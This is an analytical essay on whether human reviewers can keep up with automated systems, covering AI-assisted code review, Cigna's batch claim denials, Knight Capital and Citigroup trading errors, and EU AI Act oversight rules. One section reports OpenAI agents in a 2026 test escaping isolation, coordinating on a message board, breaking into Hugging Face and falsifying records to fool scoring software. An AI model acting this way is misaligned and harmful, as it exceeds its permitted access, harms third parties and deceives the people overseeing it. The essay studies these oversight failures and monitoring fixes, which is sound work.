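People at this company seem to have reviewed AI-written changes slightly more closely than others. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

That fits what reviewers say about themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Being strict is easier in a questionnaire than with a full queue, though. Reviewers can also be stricter with each AI-written change they examine while examining a smaller share of all changes,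 which is roughly what happened at the company.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use in both periods. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use.

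This gap nearly disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of regular contributors. The 8.1 points come from counting every change equally, so a repository that accepts thousands of AI-written changes without review greatly lowers the average. In February 2026, when the gap was especially wide, people had reviewed 62% of AI-written changes and 80% of the others. With contributor weighting, the figures were 75% and 76%.

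Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A typical contributor works on a project that reviews AI-written changes about as often as any others. But counting changes is the better way to measure how much AI-written code enters these programs without human review, because an unreviewed fault can do harm wherever it is. The low average seems to come from a limited number of busy repositories rather than a general habit of accepting AI-written code without review.

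Volume itself makes a bigger difference. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. In repositories that were active throughout, the review rate fell less, to about 40%. Because the researchers selected the accounts only by volume, some of the changes may be routine updates that need little review.

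The steady 80% for other changes also offers limited reassurance, because it counts a one-second approval as a review. Written comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early 2024 level for changes without detectable AI use, and to 36% for those with it. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers would have had to write nearly three times as many comments to maintain the earlier rate. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of reduced attention, and use these figures to argue for audits of how well developers understand their own code.

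Reviewers may also write fewer comments because they leave formatting and simple mistakes to an AI tool, rather than because they are careless. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24 developers there. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as whether a change was well designed. Most people who used AI for review thought it had made their reviews better and faster.

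But the same survey points to overload. Of those who responded, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become more difficult, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said this happened more often than before and 19% said less often. One developer said of colleagues waiting for a review, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

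AI review does not seem to have relieved the pressure. People who used it were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers with too much to review turn to AI, which would produce this pattern even if the tools help.

### Was the software company overloaded?

Most of the evidence from the company suggests that reviewers were overloaded, at least at first. Delays grew longer before the company began approving changes automatically, and reviewers kept writing about as many comments as before. If managers had told them to stop reviewing carefully, the number of comments would probably have fallen.

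But the growing queue did not force the company to route work around its reviewers. It could have slowed down, moved developers from writing to reviewing, or accepted the delay. It also chose a target that counted completed pull requests regardless of how well anyone had reviewed them. Routing work around reviewers may still have been a good decision, given the stable revert rate.

Open-source maintainers can respond differently because they can refuse work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 294 repositories in which the acceptance rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below its expected level as AI-generated contributions increased. It also cites a count that found rules about AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. About three quarters of these rules required human involvement.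 Strict rules also turn away newcomers who might have become regular contributors. Employees whose managers want more output usually can't refuse work in this way.

Records from quieter months would help show how much of the thin review came from overload. If reviewers comment on a larger share of changes when fewer arrive, they are probably short of time in busy months. If they comment just as rarely, they may have come to see review as the AI tool's job.

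### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter, signed by one of its doctors, that described the test as "not medically necessary". In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

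Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than most AI. It relies on a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software flags it for denial and a doctor signs the denial. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

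Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. When the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said this was "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give details. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approves.

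The volume was too great for proper review. At eight minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 40,000 hours, or about 160 doctors working six hours a day for two months. Yet the doctors do not seem to have been short of time in the way the benefits officer is. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which at 1.2 seconds each comes to about 40 hours, or one hour per working day. She presumably had other duties, but she could probably have found time to review a few claims properly if she had wanted to.

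The history of PxDx is better evidence that Cigna chose minimal review. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many of these claims without review because reviewing them cost more than they were worth. The system did not replace careful review that doctors could no longer keep up with. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it, said that insurers in that position "don't want to spend money to review a whole bunch of stuff". He added that Cigna would need to hire many more doctors if they had to review each denial manually.

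In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying for this test without review, and a company presentation estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna added the test to the list. If these figures are roughly right, the change would have lost money if doctors had reviewed the claims.

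Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. His argument has some merit. If the list is right, a doctor who checks each claim adds little, and checking the list carefully once would be more efficient. The doctor's signature would then be unnecessary, but it is there because laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

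Reviewers with more time would still have made some mistakes. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have shown. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided in his favour, and Cigna paid. One case is not enough to show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and neither are successful appeals if 95% of patients never appeal.

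### The Cigna lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in patients' interests) go forward, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care was needed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

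The ruling also shows how hard it can be for people to find out who or what decided their case. Drozd accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient cannot tell from a doctor's signature on a letter whether the doctor opened the file.

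In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". The distinction matters little for oversight, because a doctor can sign a list's output as quickly as an algorithm's.

One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A later filing, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), describes a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut and says Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked for more time to question a remaining Cigna witness in October 2026, and the existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

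Those documents may be better evidence on this question than any timing data. If Cigna planned for doctors to open files and the number of files then became unmanageable, volume would be a better explanation than it now seems. Whether the doctors were too busy would be irrelevant if the documents show that Cigna designed the process around a batch signature.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands as suspected militants. They said a person spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from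 an earlier sample that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. The officers' claims are hard to check without the army's records, and the six of them may not have seen how the whole army worked.

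If the officers are right, what the check covered was a bigger problem than how long it took. Confirming that the target is a man catches women the system has marked by mistake. However long the officer spends, it cannot catch the most important error, which is a man wrongly marked as a militant.

Volume alone probably doesn't explain the 20-second checks the officers described. One officer reported checking dozens of targets a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a shift, although officers may have had a lot of other work for each strike. The officers also said that commanders pressed them for more targets and that the army had widened the search from senior commanders to ordinary fighters. By their account, the army's own decisions created the volume and determined how little checking each name would get.

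If the army's description is correct, analysts did much more than the officers said, and 20 seconds was not the normal review time. The army's computer logs could help settle this, since they might show how long analysts kept each file open, which intelligence they consulted and how often they rejected a name. A written order telling analysts what to check would be even more informative, because it would show what the army wanted from them.

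### How to tell overload from choice

The length of a review is a poor guide to its depth when the three cases are set side by side.

| | Time per item | What the reviewer did | What made the volume grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Not recorded | Commented on 21% of changes, silently approved 47% and did not review 32% | AI tools and a target for output |
| Cigna, according to documents and former employees | 1.2 seconds on average | Signed denials in batches without seeing patient records | A decision to deny claims it had previously paid |
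| Lavender, according to the officers | About 20 seconds | Mainly confirmed that the target was a man | A decision to include ordinary fighters |

An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target took about 17 times as long as a Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. But the officer couldn't have found the most serious mistakes by only confirming the target's sex, and neither could the doctor without the patient's records. Some of the software company's reviewers could find such mistakes because they had the code and could choose which changes to read closely.

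If overload causes thin review, people should review more carefully when they have less to do. On a day with only 50 claims, the benefits officer should go back to spending eight minutes on each. If she still spends 50 seconds, something other than overload is causing the thin review. Cigna's scorecards might allow this comparison, because some doctors denied far fewer claims than others. If the doctors with the fewest denials spent just as little time on each claim, volume didn't cause their speed.

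This comparison can miss the effect of overload, because someone who has spent a year approving each decision in 50 seconds may carry on out of habit when the queue shrinks. An organisation could get a clearer answer by giving some reviewers, chosen at random, half the usual load for several months. If they catch a larger share of faults than their colleagues, the organisation needs more reviewers or less work. If they don't, it should look at what reviewers can see, whether they know what to look for and what their managers reward.

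How an organisation responds to a shortage of reviewers also helps show whether it wants proper review or only signatures. If it wants proper review, it will try to hire, turn work away or at least record which items nobody examined. An organisation that only wants signatures has no reason to do any of these, and may make signing faster. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors would have had no patient records to read even with a tenth of the claims.

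## What happens when events move faster than the response?

A software change does no harm while it waits for review. Trading software keeps trading while staff work out what is wrong with it, and an AI agent keeps working. The damage then depends on how long people take to respond:

harm before the stop = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to understand + minutes to stop)

A warning can help people notice a problem sooner only if someone reads it and draws the right conclusion. At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, staff generally did not look at the warnings. At Citigroup, a trader got 711 warnings at once. At OpenAI, staff investigated a warning and let the work continue.

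### Ninety-seven e-mails before trading opened

In late July 2012, a technician at Knight installed new software on the servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes what followed in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

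At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that named the order software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC concluded that the e-mails had given Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before trading began.

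One e-mail a minute is manageable, and a single one would have been enough. But the SEC does not report how many other automated messages the group received. If Knight's systems sent hundreds of harmless ones every day, staff may have reasonably learned to ignore them, as nurses can on a ward full of false alarms. The word "disabled" might also have reassured someone who did read the message. Knight lacked a person whose job was to read these e-mails and who knew what they meant.

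Once the market opened, the old program could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending new ones. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

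People noticed quickly that something was wrong. Senior staff saw large positions building up on the firm's main risk screen as soon as trading opened. But the screen raised no alerts and did not show the firm's limits, so anyone watching had to know them by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The positions appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where they came from.

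Knight's technology team therefore spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause and stop the problem while the system kept trading. At one point the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running the old program too.

At the average rate of loss, every five minutes of diagnosis cost about $50 million, so it would have been much cheaper to disconnect the system first and look for the cause later. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this. Its trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and few employees would disconnect part of such a business on their own initiative. A firm has to decide beforehand who may disconnect a system and on what evidence.

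### 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed, and the feed was down that morning. The software used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

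At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two British regulators that investigated. The trader could see only 18 of them without scrolling and could override the rest without looking at them. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens, which would have taken about 24 minutes at two seconds per warning.

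Some warnings were much more important than others, but the window listed them together. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the other regulator, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price feed it did not show the amount, $444 billion.

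But the number of warnings does not fully explain the mistake. After the trader overrode them, a short second window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and required a final confirmation. The figure was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, yet the trader clicked "OK". People who click through long warnings every day may stop reading short ones too, though neither regulator establishes that this happened here.

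The FCA traces what became of the 349 stock orders:

| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled the whole order | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value. The trading software also spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave people more time to react. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

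Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on a monitoring screen at Citigroup. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and a desk that usually handled clients' orders had taken over eight minutes earlier. Its staff did not escalate the alerts. When the market fell, they answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, without realising that it was one of the bank's own orders.

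That desk probably was overloaded, at least for a few minutes. But the 284 alerts were all one event, and according to the PRA, staff could see on the screen that they came from a single trader. A single alert with the trader's name and the total of $189 billion would have been much easier to act on. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size and staff worked through them in sequence. They saw an alert about a large rejected order too late, which contributed to a loss of $2.7 million.

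The other team had too few alerts because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the trading system had suspended an order. The team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader eventually found the mistake by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had entered another trade correctly. The FCA fined the Citigroup firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

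### An alert that staff examined

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

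OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. The table follows the company's own account in its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
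| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July |
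| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to evidence linking the agents to the attack | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI learned of its own agents' involvement a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made the attack public. It had received the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack began.

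Responders had time to investigate the alert. They correctly traced it to the test and found the message board, but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI does not explain their advice in its technical report. Suspicious network activity may have seemed normal to them because the test was meant to make agents look for security weaknesses. That would not explain why agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages.

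Overload could still have played a part if the responders were too busy to think the alert through. OpenAI's account of the decision does not mention their workload, and an outside investigation did not examine how OpenAI had responded. On the available evidence, this was an error of judgement, and more staff with the same understanding of the risk might well have given the same advice.

Poor communication within the company seems to have made it worse. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders found it again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were not aware of the board or its significance. They treated the problem as a security breach in one service, repaired that service and restarted the tests.

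It is also uncertain whether stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests OpenAI started after rebuilding the service, and the repairs did not stop them. Stopping one test would have helped only if staff had also recognised that agents were working together, and had kept similar tests switched off until they could prevent such cooperation. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

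### More than 1,100 hours of messages

The outside investigation shows that people could have read little of this activity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

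At one minute each, those messages and files would take more than 1,100 hours to read. Keeping up with them as they appeared would have required nine or ten people reading day and night. METR also had about 1,300 extremely long records of what individual agents did and thought. The investigators therefore had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, in order to fool the software that scored their work. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems read. METR did not check this claim, because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. OpenAI, however, had commented on METR's text before publication and used METR's findings in its own report.

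But a single message was enough to show that something was wrong, because the agents were not supposed to communicate at all. Having 70,000 messages made it hard to reconstruct what the agents had done, not to notice that they were misbehaving. The messages also cannot explain the decision of 27 June, because the agents only began writing them on 8 July.

### Limits that people set beforehand

No one can check 1,500 trades a second, so financial regulators require firms to build limits into their software. The SEC introduced such a requirement, the market access rule, in 2010, nearly two years before Knight's faulty trading. It requires a broker's systems to block orders that would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital, that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is clearly wrong.

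Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but it had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the rule.

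Other controls act after trading has begun. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Exchanges can also halt trading when prices move very sharply. British regulators expect firms to monitor automated trading in real time, and European rules require a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

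With controls like these, people no longer have to judge each order as it passes. They decide beforehand, when they have time to think and consult colleagues, what the software should block. That is a much better use of human judgement than watching a screen, but people can still set the limits badly or forget about them.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013. Its European desk had none, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the entire $444 billion order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff had also raised the threshold for a suspension from a 5% price movement to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years.

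Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on the total, lowered the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price trigger to 5%. A $4 billion limit would still let through an order 69 times as large as the one the trader intended. A lower limit would catch more typing errors but also block more genuine orders, much as a stricter detector misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms.

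Reviews of the limits can become symbolic too. When Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned. The market access rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply with it, but the certificate Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

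Limits suit trading because the worst errors show up in the size, price or speed of orders, but a wrongly refused housing claim looks much like a rightly refused one. The benefits agency could make its system pause if the share of refusals suddenly doubled. This would catch a serious breakdown within hours, but not the 2% of decisions that are wrong on an ordinary day.

AI agents are also harder to control because they can look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI's agents did this and found several, whereas Knight's faulty program sent orders blindly and would have stopped at any limit that Knight had connected to it. OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable and that a company needs several independent ones, so agents that get past one still face the others.

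People can also remove some causes of cheating before a test begins. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, because agents who could not find a legitimate solution looked for ways to cheat. Specialists would need a long time to check them all, and proving that a task has no solution can be difficult, but they could do this work without having to keep up with messages as they appear.

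### A monitor for what people cannot read

OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but had used it mostly on internal coding work rather than research tests. The company now wants the software to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, with only the most severe alerts paging a person at any hour.

The most important change is that a test with a severe alert is now supposed to stop unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong, whereas before it continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI expects the people who get the alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to shut down a test automatically if nobody responds.

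This rule would probably have helped on 27 June, because the alert was real and the responders knew it. But staff who think that suspicious behaviour is normal in a hacking test might still make the same misjudgement, classify the alert as a false alarm and let the test continue. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to specify which behaviour always requires a pause, such as messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated. It says it is developing such rules, which will define levels of severity and state clearly who may stop what.

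Half an hour is short compared with the July attack, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several of them. But half an hour would have been far too long at Knight, where faulty trading lost an average of about $300 million in that time. The time people get to consider an alert has to depend on how fast the system can do damage, and for very fast systems the automatic stop has to come before human review.

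OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after learning what the agents had done. And in June, staff had two weeks' notice and did not use it.

A page also needs to be rare enough for people to take it seriously. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose there were 30,000, and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in every thousand. Staff would get 30 false pages and, at the full 30 minutes each, spend 15 hours ruling them out. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim of a day's warning, so it is hard to judge whether responders would still be examining each page carefully when the real one arrived.

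## What do laws on human oversight require, and can it be done at volume?

Laws on human oversight mostly cover what the overseer must understand, what authority she needs and when she must be able to step in. Legislators have paid much less attention to her workload. If the benefits agency were in the European Union, its drafting system would almost certainly count as high-risk under the AI Act, because the act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits.

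### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. Paragraph 1 of the amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from the intended use. A provider that sells to agencies with long queues can surely foresee hurried approvals, but it is unclear whether a court would call them misuse.

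Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this takes at the benefits agency |
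|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing which claims it tends to get wrong |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a plausible draft may be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Seeing which documents the draft's figures come from |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Working out the claim herself |
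| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the drafts without leaving tenants unpaid |

An officer with 50 seconds per claim can do very little of (d), even if the override button works. She also has the legal power to stop the system, but that power is hard to use once the agency depends on the system for 500 decisions a day. Switching it off would leave her with 450 claims a day that she has no time to decide, so her managers will want a very good reason.

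Point (b) is weak. It requires the provider to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not make her better at resisting it. Spatola reports that in his own research, systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors, and a warning on the screen would not restore that ability.

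Explanations could help with (c), but they have a similar problem. Spatola cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. An explanation that takes three minutes to read would not help the officer.

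Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false identification in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25. But two people comparing the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The rule also doubles the reviewing work and gives each person a veto, so deployers will reject more correct identifications.

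The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology. Legislators might cite a large number of identifications as one reason to waive the second check.

### The deployer's duties and the missing number

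The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the agency's own duties as a deployer. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the act describes, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

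Neither article sets a maximum number of items per reviewer or a minimum review time per item. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures. An agency that gives one officer 500 decisions to review each day therefore breaks no numerical limit.

It may still break the law. A court could reasonably hold that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at 50 seconds per decision. The provider could also set a limit. If its instructions for use limit an officer to reviewing 50 drafts a day, the deployer's duty to follow them would seem to make that limit binding. But a provider that wants to market its system as labour-saving has little incentive to set one.

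The European Commission's guidance so far concerns which systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring human involvement. The human's role matters only as evidence that the system qualifies for an exemption because it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will issue others on how to meet the requirements. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a plan to develop these during 2026.

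Technical standards may add more detail. If a system conforms to a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The draft standard on human oversight, listed by the German standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on reaction times, "overload and conflict", cases where people cannot intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. These headings relate much more directly to the problem of volume than Article 14 does. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the clauses may change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the act, on quality management, had appeared by then.

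These delays are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so unfinished standards will not push them back automatically.

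Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Raising a reviewer's load from 50 decisions to 500 would change how the agency works, but it would not obviously count as a design change. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The benefits agency could therefore have several years before Article 14 applies to a system it already uses.

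The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they must now support staff in developing that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

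### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk rules, but it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which in the case of a contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

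Because of the word "solely", organisations could try to avoid all this by having somebody sign each decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a routine signature does not count, because human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The benefits officer probably fails this test. She has the authority and competence, but she cannot consider the payslips, the tenancy agreement and the landlord's letter in 50 seconds. If she does fail, her agency's decisions are legally automated, even though a qualified officer approves every one.

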